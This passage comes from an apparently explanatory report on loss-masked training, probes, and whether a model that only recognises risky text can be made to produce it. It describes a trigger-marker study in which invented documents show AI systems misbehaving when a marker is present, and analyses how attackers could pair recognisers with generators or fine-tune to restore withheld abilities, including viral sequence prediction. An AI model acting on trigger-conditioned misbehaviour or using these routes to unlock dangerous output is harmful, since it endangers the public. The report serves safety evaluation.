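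The model can also infer masked content that no single document states. A reply such as "No, I won't read you the code from my bank" shows what the masked message asked for. *Connecting the Dots* tested inference from much more scattered clues. It gave five well-known cities made-up names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 noisy facts for each, giving its distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time. The models also put 57% probability on the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

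This experiment also shows a model learning about a token it wasn't trained to predict. The loss applied only to the model's answers, and in the researchers' examples the made-up name was in the question. So the model read "City 50337" thousands of times, was trained to predict only things like distances, and came to treat the name as Paris. It also seems to have stored the answer in its weights during training, because an ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the facts in its prompt and didn't let it reason step by step.

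But inference of this kind was unreliable. After training on examples of a function, the models could often write out x − 1 but showed no sign of being able to write out x + 5. The researchers doubted that models of the time could piece together anything dangerous this way, since that would take far more complex reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, though, so their 2024 results are probably a poor guide to the limits of current models.

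Finally, the classifier can miss a risky sentence, and the model then trains on writing it. A few misses can have a large effect. Suppose a context occurs 1,100 times in the training data, and an insult follows it 100 times. Normal training would give the insult a probability of about 9%. With a perfect mask, the probability would fall towards zero. If the classifier catches 90 of the 100 insults, the model trains on 10 insults and 1,000 harmless continuations, and the probability settles at about 1%. At that point, the gradient from each missed insult pushes the insult's logit up by 0.99, and each harmless continuation pushes it down by only 0.0099, so the 10 misses balance the 1,000 harmless continuations.

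Wang and colleagues' masked model trained normally on the 97 million Reddit tokens that the classifier had scored as harmless. If the classifier was wrong about 1% of them, the model was trained to produce roughly a million tokens of toxic text. Masking more tokens would reduce this number, but would also cover more of the safe text from which the model learns what the abuse means.

### A marker the model could read but not predict

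Masking can also affect what a model learns much later. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested a way for a model to learn useful things from partly harmful data without becoming harmful in general. The paper added a new marker to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents and the same amount of ordinary text. In the invented documents, AI systems misbehave when the marker is present and behave well otherwise. The training masked the loss wherever the marker was the next token.

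After some general training on conversations, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). When tested without the marker, the model gave harmful answers to 21% of new requests for advice and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests. For a model with the same fine-tuning but without the invented documents, the rates were 49% and 41%.

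The otherwise identical model trained without the mask was much less safe after this fine-tuning. Both models picked up harmless writing styles from the fine-tuning data about equally well, so the mask had not made the model worse at learning in general.

The mask could only have mattered while the model was training on the invented documents. The general conversations did not contain the marker, and the risky fine-tuning had it in the system prompt, where there was no loss with or without the mask. So training the model to predict a single token, two training stages earlier, changed how far it generalised from bad advice.

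The researchers could not explain the effect and did not test the following possible reason, which the gradients suggest. An unmasked model learns to predict the marker from passages about misbehaviour, so its hidden states in such passages may come to represent the marker even when it is absent. The marker and the misbehaviour would then be linked in both directions, and leaving out the marker would do less to prevent the misbehaviour. With the mask, training rewards only the link from marker to misbehaviour. If this is right, masking a token withholds the ability to write it and also weakens its influence in texts where it doesn't appear.

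Even so, the masked marker's effect extended beyond the marker itself. When the system prompt said in plain English that the model was in "quarantine mode", without the marker, the share of harmful answers to requests for advice rose from 21% to 51%. The share was 43% with "simulation mode" and 38% with "sandbox mode". The model may have stored the marker's meaning close to those of related English words, or it may have reacted to wording that resembled the prompts used in fine-tuning. With the marker itself in the prompt, the model misbehaved about as often as one that had never seen the invented documents.

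## What does a linear probe show about what a model could write?

A linear probe's score is weak evidence about what a model could write, because a probe can succeed on a model that never read the relevant material and fail on a model that writes correct answers. The probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen model. If a loss-masked model learns to represent text that it never practises writing, a researcher should be able to find those representations, and a linear probe is the usual tool. Wang and colleagues used one to show that their models could tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

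### How to fit and test a probe

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model distinguishes phishing emails from ordinary ones. The developer labels 2,000 emails, half of each kind, and runs them through the model without changing its weights. For each email they save one hidden state h, usually at the last token, which in a mid-sized model is a list of about 4,000 numbers. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score

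s = w · h + b

high for phishing emails and low for ordinary ones. For a yes-or-no label, logistic regression turns s into the probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s) and adjusts w and b to reduce the loss on the labels. If the label is a measured quantity, the developer fits s to it by least squares. For a choice between four options, they fit one list of weights per option.

Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers usually fit a probe to every layer, use a validation set to choose one, and report its score on a separate test set. If they choose the layer by its test score, the reported score will be a little too high.

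Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model and the model's training data. A score of 87.8, the review's example, is hard to judge without a comparison. Probes find a lot of usable information even in a randomised version of a model, which has learned nothing. Early researchers nevertheless took high scores to mean that a model had good representations of a property, and low scores to mean that it had none.

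### When the probe learns the task itself

The labels give a linear probe information that the model may not have. With about 4,000 adjustable weights, the probe can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 emails perfectly, even a random one, so only its score on new emails is evidence about the model. Even that score is ambiguous, because the activations may only record which words an email contains. The probe could then learn from the labels that "urgent" and "verify" suggest phishing, even if the model doesn't connect those words with fraud.

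Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise the tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

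| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn arbitrary tags almost as well, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. This is the main reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a good deal. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4). The first layer probably makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

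*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from 2026, still presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy, but the measure has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of random tags right, which should have made it the least selective of those compared, though another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a control task assumes the activations contain no information about the random tags. But the activations do contain each word's identity, which alone determines its tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the real property.

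Belinkov adds that random tags suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Toxicity and fraud are properties of longer texts, so a researcher can instead shuffle the labels, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did with numerical targets, and measure how much lower the real probe's error is. The shuffle should preserve any shortcut the researcher suspects the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat the control. With phishing, a developer might shuffle labels only among emails about the same subject.

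No control of this kind shows whether the model uses what the probe finds, which Belinkov considers a main limitation of the method. In one study in the review, probes could predict a property that was useless for the model's task. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations, and a high probe score did not reliably mean that removing the property would hurt the model's predictions much. In a third study, by contrast, adjusting a model's activations along the direction a probe had found improved its handling of grammatical agreement. Belinkov concludes that probes better support relative claims, such as that one model represents a property more accessibly than another. Wang and colleagues made such a claim when they compared the AUROC scores of their five models.

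### A genome model that had not read certain viruses

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared what a probe can read from a model with what the model's own predictions show. They used their evaluation, BioRiskEval, to test the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text. Evo 2's developers had left a class of viral sequences out of its pretraining data for safety. Evo 2 is therefore an example of filtering, not of comprehension-only training, because as far as the filter worked, the model wasn't trained on those sequences.

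The first test used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viruses. A model that has learned what viral sequences normally look like should give lower probabilities to damaging mutations. Wei and colleagues therefore ranked the mutations by the probability Evo 2 gave each mutated sequence, and compared this with their ranking by measured effect. The correlation averaged 0.034, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Earlier work had treated scores this low as evidence that Evo 2 knew little about these viruses.

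Wei and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to Evo 2's activations, using 5,600 mutations with measured effects for training and 1,400 for validation. On about 148,500 other mutations, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured effects was 0.151 or 0.159, depending on the rule for choosing the layer. This was close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. They conclude that the relevant knowledge was already in Evo 2's representations.

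Their own control experiment supports a weaker conclusion. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a text model with the same number of layers and equally large activations but no training on genetic sequences. Evo 2's probe did 52.8% better, so the correlation for Llama's probe was about 0.10, roughly three times the correlation for Evo 2's own probabilities. More than half of the rise from 0.034 to 0.159 therefore requires no hidden knowledge of viruses, or even of genetics, only the labels and some general ability to represent strings of letters. The remaining difference, about 0.055, is better evidence of something Evo 2 had learned, perhaps from the genomes of other organisms.

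The comparison with ESM 2 is also uneven. Evo 2's probe learned from 5,600 labelled measurements, whereas ESM 2's score came from its probabilities alone. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) show how much labels can matter in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of protein models that differed only in whether the data included viral proteins, then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to an unfiltered model without fine-tuning. But the same measurements also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered one remained 0.091 behind. Comparing a filtered model that had labels with an unfiltered one that didn't therefore makes filtering look less effective than it was.

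Maiwald and colleagues also used a probe to predict which distant parts of a protein touch, fitting it on just 20 non-viral proteins. In models of 150 million to 3 billion parameters, filtering viral proteins out of the training data lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between the model's own probabilities and measured mutation effects by 0.124. The tasks are too different to compare the sizes of these losses. Still, a probe evidently can do well on a class of material that the model was not trained on, because it can use what the model learned from related material.

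Wei and colleagues' second probe predicted the virulence of different strains of one virus. They had data on only 369 strains, and they fitted the probe on 37 and tested it on the other 332. The best layer gave a correlation of 0.46, 77% better than the best layer of the text model, whose correlation must have been about 0.26. The result is impressive for so few training examples, but it is the best of many layers and there was no separate validation set. Similar strains may also be similarly virulent, in which case a probe could do fairly well by detecting resemblance. Wei and colleagues discuss a related objection about variation between genomes and argue that it doesn't directly apply to predicting a continuous quantity from whole genomes.

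They also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences, and the model's own predictions improved much more than the probes did:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, model's own probabilities | 0.034 | 0.164 after 2,000 steps (28.9 GPU-hours) |
| Mutation effects, probe | 0.151–0.159 | almost unchanged |
| Virulence, probe | 0.46 | at most about 5% better |

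In the virulence experiment, Evo 2 became much better at predicting the virus's sequences within 100 training steps, but the probe's performance changed little. A developer who tracked only the probe would have missed the improvement. So a model can get much better at producing a kind of sequence while a probe predicts one of the sequences' properties only about as well as before.

Evo 2 could have learned from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of the kind of sequences the filter had removed, so the closeness of the two correlations doesn't show that fine-tuning only brought out the knowledge the probe had found. The limited spread of the improvement also suggests some new learning. When the researchers held out one virus and fine-tuned on its close relatives, it took Evo 2 at most 50 steps, or 0.72 GPU-hours, to predict the held-out virus as well as it predicted harmless, familiar sequences.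 When they used more distant relatives, perplexity fell by only about 20% after 1,000 steps in one case and did not fall significantly after 2,000 in the other. If fine-tuning had only helped the model express what it already knew about the whole class, the distant relatives should have helped more.

Wei and colleagues stress that the correlations are modest and that Evo 2's current abilities can't easily be exploited for harm. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for under 3% of the variation in the mutations' ranks. The virulence probe accounts for about 21% of the variation in its target, and neither probe designed a sequence.

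### Probes that beat a model's own answers

Researchers have found similar gaps in language models. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fitted two linear probes to the hidden state just before a model chooses an option. One learned to predict the correct answer, and the other learned to predict the model's choice. They call the difference between what the first probe finds and what the model answers the knowledge-prediction gap. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the accuracies were as follows:

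| Test | Model's choice | Probe for the correct answer | Model's written answer, without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 41.7% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 91.6% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | 65.4% | not tested |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | 72.0% | not tested |

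The probe was far better than the model on TruthfulQA. On tests of specialist knowledge, which are the closest to the dangerous subjects a developer would want to withhold, it was hardly better, so it revealed almost nothing that the model's answers did not already show.

Park and colleagues suggest that models sometimes know the right answer but prefer a hasty, definite one. For about half of the questions in BBQ, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38–51%. The probe may also have chosen it more often because it learned from the labels how often this option is right. Both explanations may be true, and the accuracies can't distinguish between them.

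TruthfulQA has a similar weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on a newer, two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing would score 50%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. A supervised probe may therefore learn how correct options differ from wrong ones instead of detecting what the model knows. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a whole model, so their result doesn't prove that Park and colleagues' linear probes used the same shortcuts.

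KAPPA uses the probe's signal to try to change what the model does. It shifts the activations so that the model's choice follows the probe for the correct answer. Applied to six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, which is good evidence that the signal can affect the model's answers. The effect was much smaller in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. A one-layer version raised Qwen's multiple-choice score by 1.8 points and its accuracy in written answers by 2.5 points, to 44.2%. The probe had been 21 points ahead of the model, and the intervention turned very little of that lead into more accurate written answers.

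*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's labelled training examples can contribute to such a gap. The researchers sorted users' requests into eight classes according to what a model would need to do, such as look something up, calculate or change a booking. Linear probes on four models put 92.5–94.8% of new requests in the right class. The same models classified only 54–69% of requests correctly when asked to do so in words. But classifiers that used only the text of the requests, without the models' activations, scored 83–86%.

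The probes also got far more labeled examples than the models did. With eight equally common classes, each label carries 3 bits, so the probes' 1,600 training labels supplied 4,800 bits. The models got a description of the classes and four examples, whose labels carried 12 bits. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that this is not equal access, and that other prompts or training might let the models express the same labels. The activations did have an advantage on requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 58–62% and the text classifiers 36–39%.

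### Why recognising takes fewer bits than writing

Even when a probe does read a model's knowledge, it usually reads very little at a time. A choice among four equally likely options carries 2 bits of information (log₂ 4), and a yes-or-no judgement carries at most 1. Writing a text takes enough bits to specify all the choices the writer makes.

In the earlier phishing example, a fully trained model had a loss of 2.0 per token and a never-exposed model had a loss of 3.0. Over a 500-token email, these losses total about 1,440 bits and 2,160 bits, after dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to convert to bits. The never-exposed model therefore lacks about 720 bits of information about the email, while a perfect phishing detector supplies 1 bit.

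This overstates how hard writing is, because a writer doesn't have to reproduce one particular email. Chandak and colleagues define generation as producing any answer that belongs to the set of correct ones. If a model's output falls in that set with probability P, it lacks

log₂(1 ÷ P) bits

of what it would need to succeed every time. A model that writes a convincing phishing email once in 1,000 attempts is only about 10 bits short. Since countless emails would do, this is a realistic case, and for abuse the number may be smaller still.

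A long technical text is different if every step has to be right. Suppose it has 50 points at which the writer must choose among four plausible continuations, only one of them correct. Making every choice correctly takes 100 bits of information. If an examiner writes out the whole correct text and three wrong ones, a model needs only 2 bits to identify the correct text, because the examiner has supplied the rest. If the model must write the text alone and makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it will get all 50 right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 200 attempts. At 99% accuracy per choice, it would succeed about 60% of the time, so a small improvement in recognizing the correct continuation can greatly increase the model's chance of writing the whole text correctly.

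Chandak and colleagues found the same gap in practice with difficult mathematics problems. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the problems with and without answer options, and compared which ones it got right in each format. The agreement between the two was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but got the problem wrong when it had to produce the answer itself.

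### What a developer can conclude from a probe

A high probe score on new examples shows that a simple classifier can detect the property from the model's activations. The evidence is stronger if the probe also outperforms a probe trained on shuffled labels, a classifier that sees only the text, and a probe on an unrelated model. A high score is a good result for comprehension-only training, because the developer wants the model to keep its ability to recognize the property. It doesn't show that the model learned the property by reading the high-risk text, because probes can also succeed on models trained without that text. Only a comparison with a model that never saw the text can show that. A high score also doesn't show that the model could write the text, since the probe may have extracted only one bit of the information that writing requires.

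A low score shows even less about what a model could write. It means only that this type of probe, with these labels, did not find the property in the activations it examined. The model may represent the property in a way that a linear probe can't read, or work it out only while writing. On GSM8K, the probe on Qwen's activations found the correct answer among four options only 50.3% of the time, yet the model got 91.6% of the problems right when it wrote its own answers, presumably by working through the steps. The low probe score therefore did not show that the model couldn't do school mathematics. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) says that a probe's training data should cover the difficult cases, and a low score may reflect data that didn't. A low score is more informative if the same probe, with the same labels, works well on a normally trained copy of the model.

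A probe would give more direct evidence about writing if it predicted the next token instead of a property of the whole text. Fitting such a probe to the last hidden state before each masked token would be one way to run the earlier test, which retrains only the output vectors. The test would compare a loss-masked model with a never-exposed one to see which learns to write the text sooner.

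## Can a model that only recognises something be turned into one that produces it?

In principle, anyone with a good recogniser and a model that writes fluent general text can combine them to produce whatever kind of text the recogniser detects. A phishing detector can't write emails, but it can pick out the ones most like phishing from the output of a model that writes ordinary emails. A loss-masked language model may contain both parts, since it learned to write from harmless text and its developer wants it to recognise dangerous text. The combination works better the more often the writing model happens to produce the right kind of text and the less often the recogniser is wrong.

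### Selecting from a fluent model's output

Let x be a text and y the statement that it is a phishing email. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) ÷ p(y)

Here p(x) is the probability that the general model writes x, and p(y | x) is the recogniser's probability that x is phishing. The last term, p(y), is the share of the general model's output that is phishing, which is the same for every x and so only scales the result. Suppose the general model writes a certain newsletter 100 times as often as a certain fraudulent email, and the recogniser gives the newsletter a probability of 0.001 and the fraudulent email 0.9. Multiplying the two factors makes the fraudulent email nine times as likely as the newsletter.

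The simplest way to draw texts from this new distribution is rejection sampling. The general model writes a text, and the attacker either keeps it, with probability p(y | x), or discards it and tries again. If the attacker keeps a share q of the texts, the search takes 1/q attempts on average, and 3/q attempts are enough about 95% of the time. Each additional missing bit, as counted earlier, doubles the number of attempts.

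The table below assumes texts of 500 tokens, a machine that writes 10,000 tokens per second, and a recogniser that catches every qualifying text but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

| Share that qualifies | Average attempts | Time on one machine | False alarms per qualifying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 14 hours | 1,000 |
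| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 19 months | 1 million |

If one in 1,000 of the writer's attempts succeeds, the amount of searching needed offers no protection. At one in a billion, it would stop most individuals, though someone with 580 such machines could finish in a day. False alarms are probably the bigger obstacle, because the attacker would be left with a million wrong texts for each right one and no way to tell them apart. Selection only works well if the recogniser's false alarms are rarer than the writer's successes.

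An attacker needs far fewer attempts if the recogniser can judge unfinished texts. Suppose a text has three parts and the model gets each part right once in 1,000 attempts. It gets the whole text right once in a billion attempts, but someone who can check each part before going on to the next needs only about 3,000 attempts in all. So the number of attempts needed stops an attacker only if the model rarely gets the text right and nobody can check it piece by piece. Abuse is easy to check, but a long laboratory procedure may be very hard to check because a wrong step can read just as well as a right one.

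### Guiding the model word by word

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply the same idea to every token. They train a classifier to read the beginning of a text and predict whether the finished text will have some attribute a, such as a formal tone. They then choose the next token with the probabilities

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) · P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is the language model's ordinary prediction, and the one before it comes from the classifier. Suppose a reply begins "We will", and the model gives "sort" a probability of 0.40 and "resolve" 0.05. If the classifier expects a formal text with probability 0.1 after "sort" and 0.9 after "resolve", the products are 0.040 and 0.045. "Resolve" was eight times less likely than "sort" and is now slightly more likely.

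Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on couplets. For each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, they gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, the first line of the closing couplet. The model had to add a line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. GPT-2 never succeeded by itself. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% without changing GPT-2's weights. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic check was narrow.

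Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings on 10 million texts written by GPT-2, then combined their outputs. Those texts contained essentially no correct couplets. So classifiers can steer a model towards something that neither it nor they have practised as a whole, as long as they can detect the parts. The steered lines were less grammatical, scoring 0.44 on an automatic measure against 0.52 for GPT-2 alone.

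An earlier method, PPLM, also never succeeded. Its classifiers took GPT-2's last hidden layer as input instead of the text, and they were very poor at detecting metre and rhyme. Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from that layer. If a probe on a model's activations fails, a developer still can't rule out guided writing, because an attacker can train a separate classifier on raw text.

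FUDGE considers only the 200 tokens that the language model ranks highest at each step. If masking has pushed a token out of the top 200, FUDGE can't choose it, though an attacker could consider more candidates using more computation. More basically, the classifier can steer only towards what it can detect. A classifier that detects only the tone and layout of laboratory protocols would produce text that looks like a protocol but may not work as one. This limit matters less for phishing emails, which work mostly by looking right.

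### Pictures from classifiers

Image classifiers are a harder case because they have no general generator to supply p(x). A researcher can still start from some image and keep changing its pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's score. But maximising a recogniser's score finds its mistakes at least as readily as it finds good examples, so with an ordinary classifier the result usually looks like noise to a person, even though the classifier labels it with great confidence.

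Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, got realistic pictures by changing how they trained the classifier. For each training image x with label y, they minimised

max L(x + δ, y)

where the maximum runs over all small changes δ to the pixels. The classifier therefore had to be right even after the most damaging small change, which kept it from relying on details that people can't see. To make a picture of a class, the researchers drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to real images of that class. They then searched near it for the image that the classifier assigned to the class most strongly.

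On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, these pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. A higher score is better, but the score depends partly on how confidently another neural network classifies the pictures. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise other networks' confidence too. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones as a group, and a lower score is better. The classifier's pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. So the classifier produced recognisable pictures but was far behind a model trained to generate them.

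The classifier was right about only 45% of images, so a recogniser doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for generation. The features it relies on matter more. A classifier that can separate horses from zebras by their backgrounds may learn little about stripes, and Santurkar and colleagues had this problem with some of their classifiers.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Changing the pixels directly to fit a caption again gave noise, so they built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to the full 224 × 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together. They also shifted the image at random and added noise during optimisation. After 100 steps, which take seconds on one graphics processor, they had recognisable volcanoes, city scenes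 and national flags, although neither they nor OpenAI had trained CLIP to draw.

Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". Their evidence is mostly selected pictures, without scores such as FID, and they report that some CLIP models were "particularly bad" as generators for no obvious reason. The layers also contribute a good deal by favouring images with the broad structure of natural ones. In Bayes' rule, they are a crude substitute for p(x), as are the fitted starting images of Santurkar and colleagues. A loss-masked language model doesn't need such a substitute because it already has a very good p(x) for ordinary text.

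### Text from models that fill in blanks

Google researchers published BERT in 2018. It and similar models, called encoders, were built for tasks such as classifying text. Their training hides some tokens, and the model learns to guess them from the words on both sides. Researchers call this masking too, but it is nearly the reverse of loss masking, because the model must predict the masked tokens. Encoders therefore learned to predict words, but they never practised writing a text from beginning to end.

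Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, generated text with BERT without training it further. They started with a row of 40 blanks, picked a position at random, had BERT fill it, and repeated this many times, sometimes replacing earlier words. People rated the fluency of 100 samples from each model on a four-point scale. The smaller of two BERT models averaged 2.65 and the larger 2.37, while GPT, a left-to-right model about as large as the smaller BERT, averaged 2.80. BERT's texts were more varied than GPT's.

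The paper justified this procedure with a proof that BERT defines a proper probability distribution over sentences. Cho later withdrew that argument in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*. BERT gives a probability for each word given all the others, but these probabilities may not be consistent with any single distribution over sentences. BERT could still write fairly fluent text.

Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, made an encoder write from left to right. He added three blanks to the end of a prompt, let the model fill the first, and repeated the step with new blanks. He used DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and compared it with a version of GPT-3 of similar size. Each model saw one worked example per task:

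| Task | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (average accuracy) | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Translation (average BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| German to English | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| English to German | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| Trivia questions answered from memory | 14.3 | 26.5 |

DeBERTa wrote English translations almost as well as GPT-3. It was much worse at writing German, which Samuel attributes at least partly to its small, clean and English-only training corpus. He suggests that it did worse on the trivia questions because an encoder in training can often find a fact in the surrounding text, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. A loss-masked model may likewise learn to use the details of the risky text without learning to recall them.

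However, the encoders are weak evidence about what happens when a model isn't trained to produce text, because they were trained to predict some of it. DeBERTa's loss covered 15% of about a trillion tokens, or roughly 150 billion.

### When questions about pictures helped a model draw

*MetaMorph* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest parallel to measuring how much training a model that only recognises something needs before it can produce it. The researchers connected Llama 3 8B, a language model, to a vision encoder that turns each image into 64 lists of numbers. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images and to produce such lists from a caption. A separate image generator turned the lists into pictures. The researchers could therefore vary how much they trained the model to understand images and how much they trained it to produce them.

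A model trained on only 5,000 generation examples had an FID of 116.4. Adding all the other training data lowered the FID to 19.2, better than the 27.7 of a model trained on 5 million generation examples alone, a thousand times as many. But the comparison is unfair in two ways. Some of the other data also trained the model to produce images, such as the next frames of a video. And each model went through its data once, in batches of 1,536, so the model trained on the 5,000 examples alone had its weights updated only three or four times.

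Tong and colleagues also combined generation examples with nothing but questions about images, which removes the first problem. The numbers of updates below follow from the batch size:

| Image questions | Generation examples | Updates | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200,000 | 130 | 110.7 |
| none | 1 million | 650 | 52.8 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 780 | 28.3 |
| none | 5 million | 3,260 | 27.7 |
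| 7 million | 200,000 | 4,690 | 18.2 |

The models in the second and third rows had similar numbers of updates, but the one trained mostly on answering questions drew much better pictures than the one trained only on drawing. It also nearly matched the model trained on 5 million generation examples, with a twenty-fifth as many. If learning to understand text helped a model write it to the same degree, R would be about 0.04, and comprehension-only training would offer very little protection.

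There are good reasons not to apply that number directly to a loss-masked model. The model was trained on both tasks at the same time, whereas an attacker would start from a model that had finished its comprehension training. Stable Diffusion 1.5, already a capable image generator, drew the pixels after the researchers adapted it to the vision encoder's output. The language model only had to describe the picture in the format it read pictures in. But a loss-masked model also reads and writes in the same format, so this last point may make the parallel closer.

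Across their experiments, picture quality correlated strongly (above 0.85) with scores on general questions about images and on questions about text and charts, but only weakly with scores on questions that need specialist knowledge. This suggests that understanding helped with the general skill of producing images much more than with particular facts.

### Chameleon and Anole

In June 2024, Meta (2024) released Chameleon, a family of models that can read and produce both text and images. The public versions produced only text, and Meta said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time" because risks remained. Chameleon is not an example of a recognition-only model being turned into one that produces images, because the family could already produce them.

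The following month, Chern, Su and colleagues restored the model's ability to produce images (*ANOLE*, 2024). They froze most of the 7-billion-parameter model and trained only the output weights for image tokens, fewer than 40 million. Training used 5,859 images and took about half an hour on eight graphics processors. The sample pictures they published show that the model could clearly produce images, but they reported no scores, so it is unclear how close it came to Meta's unreleased model.

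Chameleon's original training had taught it to generate images, and Chern and colleagues set out to restore that ability. Anole therefore shows that little training is needed to reopen an output that a developer has closed. It doesn't show that a model which had only ever read images could learn to generate them as easily. Anole is also weak support for the hypothesis that masking suppresses a token mostly near the output. Training the output weights was enough to restore image generation, but Chameleon's lower layers had already learned to prepare images for output, and a loss-masked model's lower layers may not have learned to do the same for masked text.

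### Facts that don't cross from reading to drawing

Later work on models that both understand and generate images is less encouraging for an attacker than MetaMorph. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that training on both tasks made a model with shared weights better at understanding images but worse at generating them. It had the opposite effect on a model with separate weights for text and images. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared more than 30 models and found that those with added image generation generally did worse on standard understanding tasks than the models they were based on. *What Generation Knows* (2026) reports that putting both abilities in one model has not yet made them work together effectively.

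In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can draw what it understands. Some prompts required arithmetic, such as "the same number of erasers as calculated by 3 - 2", and others required following a chain of made-up rules to work out which animal to draw. BAGEL, an open model that handles both text and images, averaged 0.03 out of 1 when it drew straight from the prompt and 0.51 when it first worked out the answer in writing. It could therefore solve many of the problems, but it rarely drew the right answer without writing out the solution first.

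They found much the same with facts. They fine-tuned the language side of several models on profiles of invented characters, but the models mostly failed to use the profiles when drawing. Written reasoning again helped a great deal, apparently by retrieving the fact and putting it into words that the image generator could use. MetaMorph, by contrast, drew a butterfly when asked for "the animal resulting from a monarch caterpillar's metamorphosis", without writing out any steps. But that is one of a few examples its developers chose to show, and it relies on a fact that is very common on the web.

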